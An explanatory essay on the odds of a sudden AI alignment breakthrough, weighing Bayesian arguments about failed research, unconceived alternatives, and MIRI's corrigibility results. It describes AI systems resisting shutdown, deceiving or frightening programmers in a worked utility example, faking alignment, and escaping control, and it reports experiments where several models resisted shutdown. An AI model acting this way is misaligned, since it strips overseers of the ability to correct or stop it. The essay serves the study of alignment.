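# Could a breakthrough in AI alignment come suddenly, and what do past failures say about the odds?

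## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody has yet shown a method that does this for systems far more capable than people. Researchers have been trying since the early 2000s, and many of their attempts failed. Critics refuted some, the inventors abandoned others, and some stalled short of their stated goal. All of these count as failed attempts, though a refutation is much stronger evidence than a project that ran out of staff. Some people think a brilliant new approach might still turn up, even next year, however many attempts have failed, while others think the obstacles found along the way make that unlikely.

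Developers steer AI models largely by having people judge the models' outputs and training the models towards the outputs people prefer. This works well enough while people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay whose writer is pessimistic about the research but explicitly not a doomer, argues that the unsolved problem is how to supervise superhuman models, since people can no longer do so reliably.

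The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes a world in which AI agents act against their makers' intentions, nobody corrects them, and humans permanently lose control of civilization. The agents might, for example, resist being shut down, lie about their capabilities, or escape from the computers meant to hold them. Many AIs with different aims could do this without coordinating and still end up with all the power. Meanwhile, the companies and states that build AI have reasons to build more capable systems, and to do it before someone else does.

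### What would count as solving it

The odds of a solution depend on what counts as one, and the standards in use differ a lot. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), starts from two goals that are in tension. Safety means avoiding the loss of control just described. Benefits means that some people have access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do for them. Superintelligent AI is AI that is vastly better than human experts at nearly every mental task. Only access is required, so Benefits still holds if people could cure cancer with it but choose not to. Carlsmith considers the problem solved when both goals are met, developers have built superintelligent agents, and they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities.

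Those last two conditions distinguish a solution from other ways of not failing. A world that never builds superintelligent agents has *avoided* the problem, while one that builds them and stays in control, but trusts them only with mathematics in a sealed environment, has *handled* it. In early 2025 Carlsmith wrote that humanity was avoiding the problem, though perhaps not for much longer. He would also accept giving up some of the benefits for safety. The chance of a tolerable future can therefore be a good deal higher than the chance of a solution.

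Yudkowsky uses a much cruder test. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he asks for an AI that carries out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If anyone survives, he says, you have solved alignment. Carlsmith lists several standards far more demanding than his own, but only to set them aside.

| Standard | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Any survivors (Yudkowsky) | A powerful AI performs one decisive task without near-certain extinction |
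| Solving the problem (Carlsmith) | Safety and Benefits, with superintelligent agents whose main capabilities people can safely use |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control in roughly the first few decades of superintelligence |
| Safety at all scales | Readiness to build even the most powerful possible agents safely |
| Fully competitive safety | The same readiness, at so little extra cost that careful developers keep pace with reckless ones |
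| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever |
| Complete alignment | AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection |

The table shows that Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, has a much laxer standard on risk than Carlsmith. This suggests that his pessimism doesn't come from setting the bar absurdly high. His standard is stricter in one respect, because the task has to be big enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI afterwards, whereas Carlsmith counts the problem as solved even if a more reckless developer is about to cause a catastrophe.

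A *breakthrough* is a single new idea or result that provides a credible method for aligning very capable AI, where no method was known before. In an earlier draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith points out that, strictly speaking, the AI only has to be safe, and nobody has to verify that it is. Developers could therefore succeed by luck, with a system that turns out to behave well for reasons they never understood. That would be a very welcome solution of a sort, but it would not count as a breakthrough because it would not provide a credible method.

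### The 2021 discussion and the word "miracle"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. In early September 2021, he answered questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, in an online chat room. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the general abilities of a person. The transcript is titled *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

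A guest asked how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he were dictator. His first thought was "I don't know." He saw no way out "through hard work alone" and thought the only option left was to hope for a miracle that violated some part of his model of the situation, and to be in a good position to use it. Another guest asked whether the problem was mainly technical or mainly social, and he said technical. He argued that even a handful of well-coordinated projects would not know how to align an AI strong enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one three months or two years later.

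Yudkowsky was scathing about most research of the time because he thought researchers avoided the hard problems and chose projects sure to yield a publishable paper. But he still saw some value in further attempts. He considered the foundational ideas of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, all wrong, yet said that with another ten people like Christiano, "something might go right." When a guest objected that big problems are solved by people who solve many small ones, Yudkowsky did not deny that small results add up over decades, but he suspected that the guest expected more decades and an easier problem than he did.

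On LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers argue, a commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* offered an analogy for Yudkowsky's complaint. In it, Yudkowsky worries about ageing, and a crowd of people say they agree but propose ways to treat cancer with radiotherapy. Their work may be fine, but it doesn't address the main problem, which needs a large theoretical breakthrough.

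Some readers took the word "miracle" to mean that Yudkowsky saw almost no chance of success. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, corrected them, explaining that the word was meant to convey surprise, and proposed "surprising positive development" as a replacement. Akash and Thomas, who later drew up a list of possible miracles, also had reservations about the word. They thought it suggested odds below 1% and encouraged people to wait and hope when they could be doing something.

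One reader thought that Bensinger's replacement still blurred the distinction between a surprise that your model allows and one that shows your model is wrong. If you buy a lottery ticket and win a million dollars, you are surprised, but you don't have to change your understanding of lotteries, since somebody had to win. You would have to change it if you won without buying a ticket. In AI, a wave of researchers independently switching to safety work would be a surprise of the first kind. Yudkowsky's model would be wrong if capable AIs turned out to naturally accept correction and shutdown, a property that researchers call corrigibility and that he thinks is unnatural for intelligent systems.

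People understand lotteries well enough to know that a win without a ticket has a negligible probability. Nobody understands the future of AI nearly so well, so forecasters should expect events to contradict their models now and then. That is a reason to hold a pessimistic forecast less firmly, and equally a reason to fear difficulties they have not thought of.

Surprising positive developments, meaning any good events that contradict a pessimist's model, also include more than breakthroughs. Only the first four of the nineteen entries on Akash and Thomas's list concern new research agendas, including one in which a newcomer sees the problem from an entirely new perspective. Most of the others would be good luck about AI or the world. For example, deceptive behavior might arise less readily in training than people fear, or computing power might become scarce and leave more time for alignment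 work.

### Two claims that do not contradict each other

A hopeful person could argue that a failed approach is evidence only about that approach and its near relatives. Nobody can show that the ideas no one has had yet would all fail. Few people have looked for a solution so far (Akash and Thomas counted fewer than 300), they have similar training and taste, and much of their early work concerned an idealized kind of AI quite unlike the language models that companies later built. In other sciences, one gifted person has sometimes found what everyone else had missed. On this view, another disappointing year is little evidence against a breakthrough, and the next idea might work.

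The pessimist answers that the reason one approach fails often applies to others. If a method fails because people cannot judge the outputs of a system smarter than they are, every untried method that relies on such judgment has the same fault, whoever invents it. A known reason for failure that applies this broadly is an *obstacle*. A new idea has to get past all of the obstacles before others build the dangerous systems. On Yudkowsky's account, it also has to work on the first serious try, since nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Such an idea is possible, but it is a lot to expect.

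As worded, these positions are compatible. "Failed work never rules out a new idea" is a claim about possibility, which someone can accept whether they put the chance at 1% or 40%. "Known obstacles make a new idea unlikely to succeed" is about probability, and it concedes that success is possible. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from offering one claim as a rebuttal of the other. Even *AGI Ruin*, one of the bleakest documents in the field, disclaims any proof of impossibility.

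The disagreement is about how much the failures so far should lower the estimated probability of a sudden breakthrough in AI alignment. Optimists who say "hardly at all" need to argue that researchers have tried very few of the possible approaches. Pessimists need to show that the obstacles also apply to approaches nobody has described yet.

### Existence, timing and suddenness

"Will alignment be solved?" runs together three questions that can have quite different answers.

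Yudkowsky thinks the alignment problem has a solution. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work. He guesses that people who had this book could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

His pessimism is mainly about whether anyone will find a solution in time. Science normally has as many years and retries as it needs, and he expects alignment to have too few of either. Even someone certain that a solution exists could think success unlikely because of the deadline alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the solution rests on a single insight, which has the same small chance of occurring to somebody in any given year, so that the average wait is thirty years. If only five years remain, the chance of having the insight by then is about 15% (one minus e to the power of −5/30). If putting the idea to use takes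 two of those five years, the chance drops below 10%.

Whether a breakthrough could come suddenly depends largely on whether the word means an idea or a solution people can rely on. An idea can occur to someone in an afternoon and then take years of work before anyone can rely on it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that even the miracle he had in mind would not be instant, because some minimum of work would follow. Whether progress is sudden is also a separate question from whether it comes in time, since a breakthrough could arrive a year too late and many small improvements could add up to a solution early enough.

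The chance of solving alignment in time is the chance that a solution exists multiplied by the chance that people find it in time if it exists. If those chances are 90% and 10%, the product is 9%. The chance of solving it in time through a *sudden* breakthrough is smaller still, because the 9% also includes gradual progress.

### What a failed search is worth

The standard tool for deciding how far evidence should move a belief is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

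posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability you give a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability you give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

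Suppose a woman has lost her keys and thinks they are equally likely to be in her flat or at the office, so her prior odds on the flat are 1 to 1. She searches the flat for ten minutes, which would find the keys 60% of the time if they were there, and finds nothing. The chance of finding nothing was 40% if the keys are in the flat and 100% if they are at the office. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.4, her posterior odds are 0.4 to 1, and the probability that the keys are in the flat has fallen from 50% to about 29%.

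The probability also depends on how thorough the search was. If she had only glanced at the kitchen table, with a 5% chance of spotting the keys, the ratio would be 0.95 and the probability would fall to about 49%. If she had searched the whole flat thoroughly, with a 99% chance of finding them, it would fall to about 1%. It never reaches zero, so "the search has not ruled out the flat" is true in every case and nearly useless for deciding where she should look next. The prior matters too. If she had begun 90% sure the keys were in the flat, she would still be 78% sure after the ten-minute search.

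Most of the disagreement is about how thoroughly researchers have searched for a solution to alignment. Optimists think they have examined only a small part of the possible approaches. Pessimists think the search has been closer to thorough, and that it also taught researchers things that bear on the approaches they haven't tried. An attempt abandoned for lack of money should change the estimated odds of a breakthrough very little, because the search ended early, while a refuted attempt should change them more.

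The same evidence also bears differently on the three questions. The woman's failed search gives her no reason to doubt that her keys exist, but good reason to doubt that she will catch her train. Likewise, failed alignment research is weaker evidence about whether a solution exists than about whether anyone will find it in time. It also affects how likely a solution is to come suddenly. If a solution were going to arrive gradually, some partial success should be visible beforehand. To the extent that years of work have produced none, success is less likely overall, but any success that does come is more likely to be sudden.

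## Why might failed work leave room for an idea nobody has had?

People who consider past failures weak evidence about the odds of a breakthrough usually rely on one of four arguments. First, researchers can only fail at ideas they have had. Second, few people have looked for a solution, and not for long. Third, the field may have dismissed whole families of approaches by mistake. Fourth, a flawed idea can contain part of a good one. These arguments are independent, and they have quite different implications for when a solution would come and how suddenly.

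### Theories that scientists missed

A scientist can support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this only works if the true theory was among the candidates. The physicist Pierre Duhem used light as an example. If an experiment shows that light is not a swarm of particles, it doesn't follow that light is a wave, since it might be something nobody has imagined.

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, supports this worry with an argument from history in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* summarizes. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the next theory, but nobody had thought of it yet. Stanford finds the same pattern in nearly every field, and he concludes that there are probably good theories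 today that nobody has thought of.

Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, adds that this pattern lies in scientists rather than their theories. Today's theories may be much better than older ones, but it is hard to believe that today's scientists are more imaginative than Newton.

The argument also applies to alignment. Some pessimists reason that the problem is close to hopeless because every approach anyone has thought of fails. That conclusion depends on the list of approaches being complete, and Stanford's history is a good reason to doubt that it is.

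The parallel has limits, though. Light behaves in some way, so even if every known theory of light is wrong, there is a correct one to find. Nothing similar guarantees that people can find a way to control systems smarter than themselves. Paul Christiano accepts this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin* that is otherwise much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He points out that researchers in other fields often choose problems that look just about solvable, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, and "there is no one ensuring that the game is 'fair'".

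A missed alignment method also has to meet a higher standard than a missed scientific theory. The theory only had to fit the existing evidence about as well as the accepted one did, while the method has to work on systems that nobody has built yet. And in all of Stanford's cases somebody did eventually think of the successor, so those cases can't show how often people search for something and never find it.

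History is even less useful for predicting when a new idea will arrive. Nearly two thousand years separate Aristotle from Descartes, but *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, gives the example of Augustin-Jean Fresnel's ether theory of light, which a better theory displaced within a few decades. Someone who expects an unconceived solution to exist can't tell from this record whether it will take five years or five hundred.

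### A small and young field

Dellsén thinks that Stanford's worry is serious for some theories and not for others, depending on how well people have searched for rivals. He gives a formula for how confident you should be that something doesn't exist, given that nobody has found it:

P(none exists | none found) = 1 / [1 + (1 − s) × (1/a − 1)]

By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is nothing to find after a search fails depends on *a*, that probability before the search, and *s*, the probability that the search would have found something if it existed. In Dellsén's example, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.9, so the failure of a thorough search raises the probability that there is nothing to find from 0.2 to about 0.71. If *s* is only 0.1, the probability rises only to about 0.22.

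He lists four signs that *s* is high: people find the subject natural to think about, researchers are willing to consider alternatives, the community is large and skilled, and it has had plenty of time. Alignment does badly on at least three of these, because minds far more capable than ours are hard to think about and the field is small and young.

Physicists had been fairly sure of the Higgs particle since the mid-1980s because there seemed to be no other way to make their theory consistent, and experiments at CERN eventually proved them right. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) uses this case to explain its formal result, which is that failing to find an alternative makes it more likely that there is none. The failure alone doesn't show how much more likely, though, and the increase may be tiny. With the Higgs, a large and expert field had decades to look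 for an alternative, and alignment has had no comparable search.

Optimists add that hard scientific problems have typically taken thousands of researchers several decades, so you would expect slow progress from a few hundred people even if the problem is solvable. Researchers' despair isn't much evidence that the problem can't be solved either, because people working at the edge of a subject feel stuck most of the time. The Wright brothers' gloom about flight suggests that researchers sometimes feel this way even shortly before they succeed.

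The number of researchers is a crude measure of how much a field has explored, however. A company with a hard technical problem usually gives it to its best people rather than hiring ten thousand more. Large groups have to coordinate, which encourages conformity, and newcomers who don't yet understand the problem tend to drift towards whatever is easy to measure. Alignment also lacks a test like profit, which eventually shows who was right in business. More people can therefore mean many new groups working on the same few ideas. But people who work independently do explore more, just as many start-ups explore more than one big firm. The number of different approaches people have seriously tried seems to matter more than the number of people. A small headcount is some evidence that few approaches have been tried, but it isn't proof.

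The small-field argument also has a drawback for optimists. If past work had little chance of finding a solution, more work of the same kind should also have little chance. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a solution existed, and past work had only a 10% chance of finding it if it did. After that work failed, the chance that a solution exists would still be about 78%, but another stretch of equally effective work would have only about an 8% chance of success (10% of 78%). Anyone who expects better needs a reason to think that the next stretch will be larger or better directed.

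### What one group's failures show

Christiano uses a version of this argument against Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is difficult comes largely from Yudkowsky's own experience working on it. But society has put very little effort into the problem, and Christiano doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems established fields routinely solve. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, which Christiano considers "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. If MIRI had only a 10% chance of finding a formula, assuming one existed, its failure should lower someone's confidence that corrigibility is workable from 70% to about 68%.

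Christiano also thinks that Yudkowsky gives up on techniques too quickly when they don't solve the problem straight away. To show that a line of research is hopeless, a critic has to show that it fails however future researchers fill in the details, and those researchers will know more than anyone does now. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky expects future AIs to find unforeseen ways of causing trouble, but is much less willing to expect future humans to find unforeseen solutions. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems before the first critical try. If he is right, that is a reason to expect more from future attempts than from past ones.

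Some of Christiano's reply is less persuasive. He questions Yudkowsky's grasp of how science works, partly because Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs and expected AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Two predictions are weak evidence about anyone's judgment. Christiano is also hardly neutral, since Yudkowsky had dismissed his foundational ideas as all wrong the year before.

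Still, he seems right that MIRI's lack of success shows little by itself, and he doesn't use it to argue that alignment is easy. He agrees that many projects miss the key difficulties and that no plan at the time was likely to work without a lot of revision. He concludes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that people may fail even if it turns out to be easy. The argument is weaker where a group produced an explanation of why its approach failed, because an explanation can be correct even if only five people worked on it.

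### Shared mistakes and neglected approaches

Critics of Stanford insist that scientists failed to conceive of later theories for particular reasons rooted in their circumstances, as Sample notes in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*. In alignment, the reason might be a mistaken assumption that nearly everyone shares. If so, even a large amount of failed work based on that assumption would reveal little about ideas that reject it.

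The Fermi paradox is a possible precedent. For decades, people wondered why there was no sign of alien civilizations when rough estimates suggested there should be many, and they invented elaborate explanations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord later argued that the mistake was in the estimates. Multiplying single best guesses hides enormous uncertainty, and once you allow for it, an apparently empty galaxy isn't very surprising. If they are right, no amount of work on those explanations would have helped.

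One such mistake may concern *inner alignment failure*, in which developers train a system towards one goal and it ends up pursuing others. Researchers generally try to prevent this, but human values may have arisen this way. Evolution favored people who left descendants, and the brain's reward system reinforces things like eating, but people came to care about many other things. If so, alignment researchers have been trying to eliminate the only process known to have produced human values. They could instead study which values emerge from which kinds of training, and then try to bring about a failure whose results people could live with.

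A serious objection is that an AI that had learned to like helping people might, once it was powerful enough, discover a substitute for helping that it liked better and that did nobody any good. People did something similar when they invented aspartame. They had evolved a taste for sweetness because it was a sign of calories, and aspartame is sweet with hardly any calories. Supporters reply that this kind of process produces a growing variety of values, and that even a small share of them directed at human welfare could avert the worst futures. That isn't very reassuring, since a greater variety can include more bad values. The idea is a good example of how a region might go unsearched, but nobody has shown that the region contains a solution.

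Some philosophers have objected to Stanford that modern scientific communities are larger and better connected than earlier ones, so they should miss fewer ideas. Stanford replies that the biggest changes in how science works have had the opposite effect. Wealthy amateurs could study whatever they liked, whereas professionals depend on the good opinion of their colleagues. Since the Second World War, most academic scientists have also had to persuade a panel of those colleagues before they can start a project.

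He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. Thomas Kuhn considered young researchers the most likely to overturn accepted ideas, but the share of competitive research awards from the US National Institutes of Health that went to researchers under 40 fell from over half in 1980 to less than 17% in 2003.

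Alignment doesn't fit this picture very well. MIRI was an independent nonprofit, and nobody needed a grant panel's approval to post an idea on LessWrong. Another result Stanford mentions in the same paper seems more relevant. In Zollman's models of idealized scientific communities, sharing information faster brought agreement sooner but also made the community more likely to settle on a mistaken or inferior view. A few hundred people with similar training who read the same forum are at some risk of this.

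Even so, the neglect of an approach is only weak evidence that it is promising. It may have no followers because everyone shared an assumption that kept them from seeing it, or because several competent people looked at it for an afternoon and saw why it wouldn't work. It can be hard to tell which from outside. The failure of other approaches may not lower a neglected one's chances, but those chances were probably low to begin with, as they are for most unusual ideas. The case for paying some people to explore such approaches is stronger than the case for expecting any particular one to succeed.

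### Mistakes in the right direction

Adam Shimi wrote *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) as part of his work at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. He said he wouldn't bet on any current proposal but thought the field was making progress. The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Together they formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved in order to prove Fermat's last theorem.

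Shimi thinks most science advances like this. Copernicus's sun-centered theory at first predicted observations less well than the old earth-centered astronomy. Even Einstein, the usual example of a lone genius, drew on many unconvincing attempts by others to unify mechanics and electromagnetism.

Shimi sees the same thing in alignment. The research group ARC posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting an AI to report what it knows. Shimi disagreed with ARC's framing of the problem and with every proposed solution, but he thought the exercise was valuable because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't. He also preferred a varied group of researchers to ten copies of the best one, since any single approach yields less new evidence over time.

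One of several readers who objected in the comments pointed out that many ideas that look like garbage really are garbage, and asked what had distinguished the good ones at the time. Without an answer, a list of great ideas that once looked bad is little help in judging the next bad-looking idea. The reader also noted that alignment researchers need a solution to their particular problem, so it isn't enough for flawed work to lead to a solution to some other important one.

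One of Shimi's own examples illustrates the difficulty. He says that computer science emerged from an arid debate about the foundations of mathematics. That result was very valuable, but some participants had wanted to show that mathematics could be both complete and consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that this is impossible for any system capable of ordinary arithmetic, under fairly mild conditions. Another reader cited Gödel to argue that a few people should try to prove alignment impossible, so that the field doesn't rely entirely on a solution existing. According to that reader, Shimi was open to the idea.

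This argument also fits poorly with the others. If failed attempts teach researchers a lot about the problem, some of the lessons may be discouraging, and an optimist can't count only the encouraging ones. It also gives little support to hopes of a sudden breakthrough. Shimi thinks people very rarely solve a big problem through one clearly adequate idea. He describes steady progress built from many partly correct ideas, even if the last step looks abrupt to outsiders. That kind of progress takes time. In 2022 he called a deadline of 5 to 15 years tight and didn't know whether the field would meet it, and more than four of those years have now passed.

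### The perpetual motion problem

All four arguments also apply to perpetual motion, and they shouldn't make anyone more hopeful about it. Inventors have only failed with the designs they thought of. Serious scientists spend almost no time on the problem. Physicists dismissed the area long ago and treat anyone who reopens it as a crank. Perhaps one of the failed machines has a clever part.

People are confident that perpetual motion machines won't work because the laws of thermodynamics rule them out. Experiments support those laws extremely well, and they apply to every machine, including the ones nobody has designed. The number of failed machines adds little to that confidence. Nobody has found a comparable law against alignment, so its prospects are better than those of perpetual motion, but that is very little reason for optimism.

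The bare claim that someone might have a brilliant idea applies equally well to every unsolved problem, so we learn nothing about alignment in particular from it. Some philosophers have made a similarly broad argument against scientific theories, imagining powerful beings who manipulate our experience so that a theory only appears to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanford sets this argument aside because it threatens every belief equally and so reveals nothing about science in particular. He looks for historical cases instead.

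That claim does not imply any minimum probability of success. An optimist also has to argue something specific to alignment, such as that the reasons for past failures would not apply to a new idea.

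## What do known obstacles show that a count of failures does not?

When an attempt fails and nobody knows why, researchers can rule out that attempt and perhaps be a little less confident in similar ones. If somebody works out the reason, it may also apply to attempts that nobody has made yet. For example, if a drug for a brain disease doesn't help patients and chemists find that its molecules are too large to get from the blood into the brain, they can usually rule out other drugs of that size without testing them.

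Knowing why an approach failed can change the odds much more than knowing only that it failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a problem has a hundred possible approaches, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works, and each is equally likely to be that one. If one approach fails for unknown reasons, the chance that another works is still about 49.7%. If researchers find that the reason it failed applies to sixty of the hundred, the chance falls to about 29%. If they are only half sure they have the right reason, it is about 39%.

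A single failure can be strong evidence for pessimism if the explanation for it is correct and applies to most of the alternative approaches. Even a correct explanation can leave some approaches open. Large molecules generally can't get into the brain unaided, for example, but chemists have got some in by attaching them to molecules that the body already carries across.

### The shutdown problem

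MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is useful here because its researchers explained why their attempts failed. They imagined an AI agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score under a scoring rule (a *utility function*) that its programmers wrote. Shutdown usually lowers its score, since the agent can't earn any more points. An agent that can prevent its shutdown therefore has a reason to, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Telling it that the programmers wrote the wrong rule doesn't help, because it evaluates the correction by the rule it already has.

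Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a rule that removes this incentive. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, ensures that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its normal job. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

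An obvious fix is to award points for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. The difficulty is choosing how many. Suppose the agent's job is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By sacrificing 5 points' worth of work, the agent can either deceive them into thinking all is well, which lowers the chance to 10%, or frighten them, which raises it to 90%. These are its expected scores:

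| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Deceive them | Frighten them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

With no reward for shutting down, the agent does best by deceiving the programmers. With a reward of 200 points, it does best by frightening them into shutting it down, perhaps by causing deliberate harm. Soares and colleagues proved that such incentives always appear if the reward is low enough or high enough. At 100 points the agent behaves well, but only because the reward happens to equal the value of the job. If good luck makes the job worth 300, the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown.

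The reward therefore has to change as the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to the event its makers want to control, and the MIRI paper tried a version of this. If someone presses the button, the agent receives

shutdown score + (expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does)

The correction in brackets makes the agent expect the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Once somebody presses it, the correction is fixed, and the agent gets the highest total by shutting down properly.

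This correction solves the original problem but creates two others. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button takes slightly more work. If the machines fail to stop, the agent's shutdown score will be terrible, but the correction will make up the whole difference, so the agent has no reason to do the extra work, however dangerous unstoppable machinery would be.

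The other difficulty arises because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score given no press is 10. The correction gives it the same expected score if the arm does press the button, so it builds the arm. In a more serious case, an agent could commit to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that somebody would shut it down.

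Soares and colleagues also rejected two other patches. The first was to add penalties for deception, which gives the agent a reason to search for manipulation that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second was to leave the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn the goal from people. But an agent told to learn what gives people the most inner satisfaction may work out which drugs do that best and resist anyone who tries to stop it from giving people those drugs.

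Some later theorems seemed to show that an agent uncertain about people's wishes would accept their corrections. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), whose title refers to a formal model of learning people's goals from their behavior, points out that those theorems assume the agent's model of the reward contains no errors, and a plus sign instead of a minus can be enough to break the guarantee.

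### How far the shutdown result reaches

Several of these failures have the same cause. An agent that compares everything on a single scale will usually prefer either the future in which it continues or the one in which it stops, and will act on that preference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) turns this into a more general theorem. No single reward that an agent tries to maximize can satisfy all five of MIRI's requirements across the whole class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or overwrite its own reward.

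That rules out many designs nobody has written down. But it doesn't cover agents that keep several rewards separate instead of adding them up, and a single reward might still work in some of the environments. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a design that meets six shutdown requirements if certain conditions hold and its builders take some physical precautions. *Human Control* (2023) uses a different test from MIRI's list, under which an agent solves a shutdown problem if the expected result for the human is no worse than neutral.

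Another way to avoid the obstacle is to drop the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained some in simple grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers wanted the agents to have no preference between long and short games, so that they would have no reason to keep themselves running longer. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and chose almost randomly between lengths.

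The philosopher David Thorstad objects that an ideal agent of this kind would choose the short game half the time even if a longer one offered a thousand times as many coins. People often want an agent to carry on because it can do more good that way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also doubts that the theorems support the fear of catastrophe. For that, agents would have to resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe and people were urgently telling them to stop, not just have some reason to keep running. An agent might have many goals, including respect for what people want. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat the revolting thing it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. One prominent theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button, which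 would be false of an agent that minded disobeying a request.

This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but a pessimist can reply that nobody knows how to make sure an AI cares about such requests. Experiments on existing models don't settle the question either. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

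Those results suggest that confusion explained much of the behavior, and no model was about to cause serious harm. They are weak evidence about a much more capable agent with a strong reason to resist. Still, someone who had read only the 2015 theorems might have expected clear instructions to make less difference.

### The obstacles in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky cites the shutdown failures in *AGI Ruin*, but most of that essay concerns obstacles that he thinks apply to future proposals too. The most important is that developers can't train a dangerous AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behavior carries over to conditions in which a mistake would be fatal. He thinks avoiding those conditions doesn't help, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

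Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that good behavior would carry over to more capable AI. Some problems may not appear until an AI is very capable. For example, it has to understand its situation well before it can pretend to be aligned to fool its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems will appear even later than this one, if its timing is typical. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it realistically, and find a fix that still worked on a much smarter system. He expects training against toy versions of a takeover to produce superficial patches.

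He also thinks that an AI's abilities will carry over better than its goals. If an AI has a false belief about the world, its predictions go wrong, and training can correct the belief. Training has no similar way to correct a goal that fits all the training examples but leads to terrible results in other situations. His evidence is human evolution, which produced people who can fly to the Moon but also use contraception. He calls this the one known case of an outside process producing general intelligence. He is right that it deserves some weight, but one case is a poor basis for near-certainty about a different process.

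How widely these obstacles apply depends on how people build AI:

| Obstacle | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Good behavior must carry over from safe training to dangerous use | Developers shape the AI mainly by training it, although Yudkowsky expects a similar problem with other methods |
| Training an AI towards a goal doesn't give it that goal | The training process selects for behavior and leaves the AI's inner goals open |
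| Nobody can reliably install or check particular inner goals | Developers lack a good understanding of what goes on inside the AI |
| Human ratings contain systematic errors, and an AI can get high ratings by fooling people | Developers rely on human ratings, whatever the AI is like inside |
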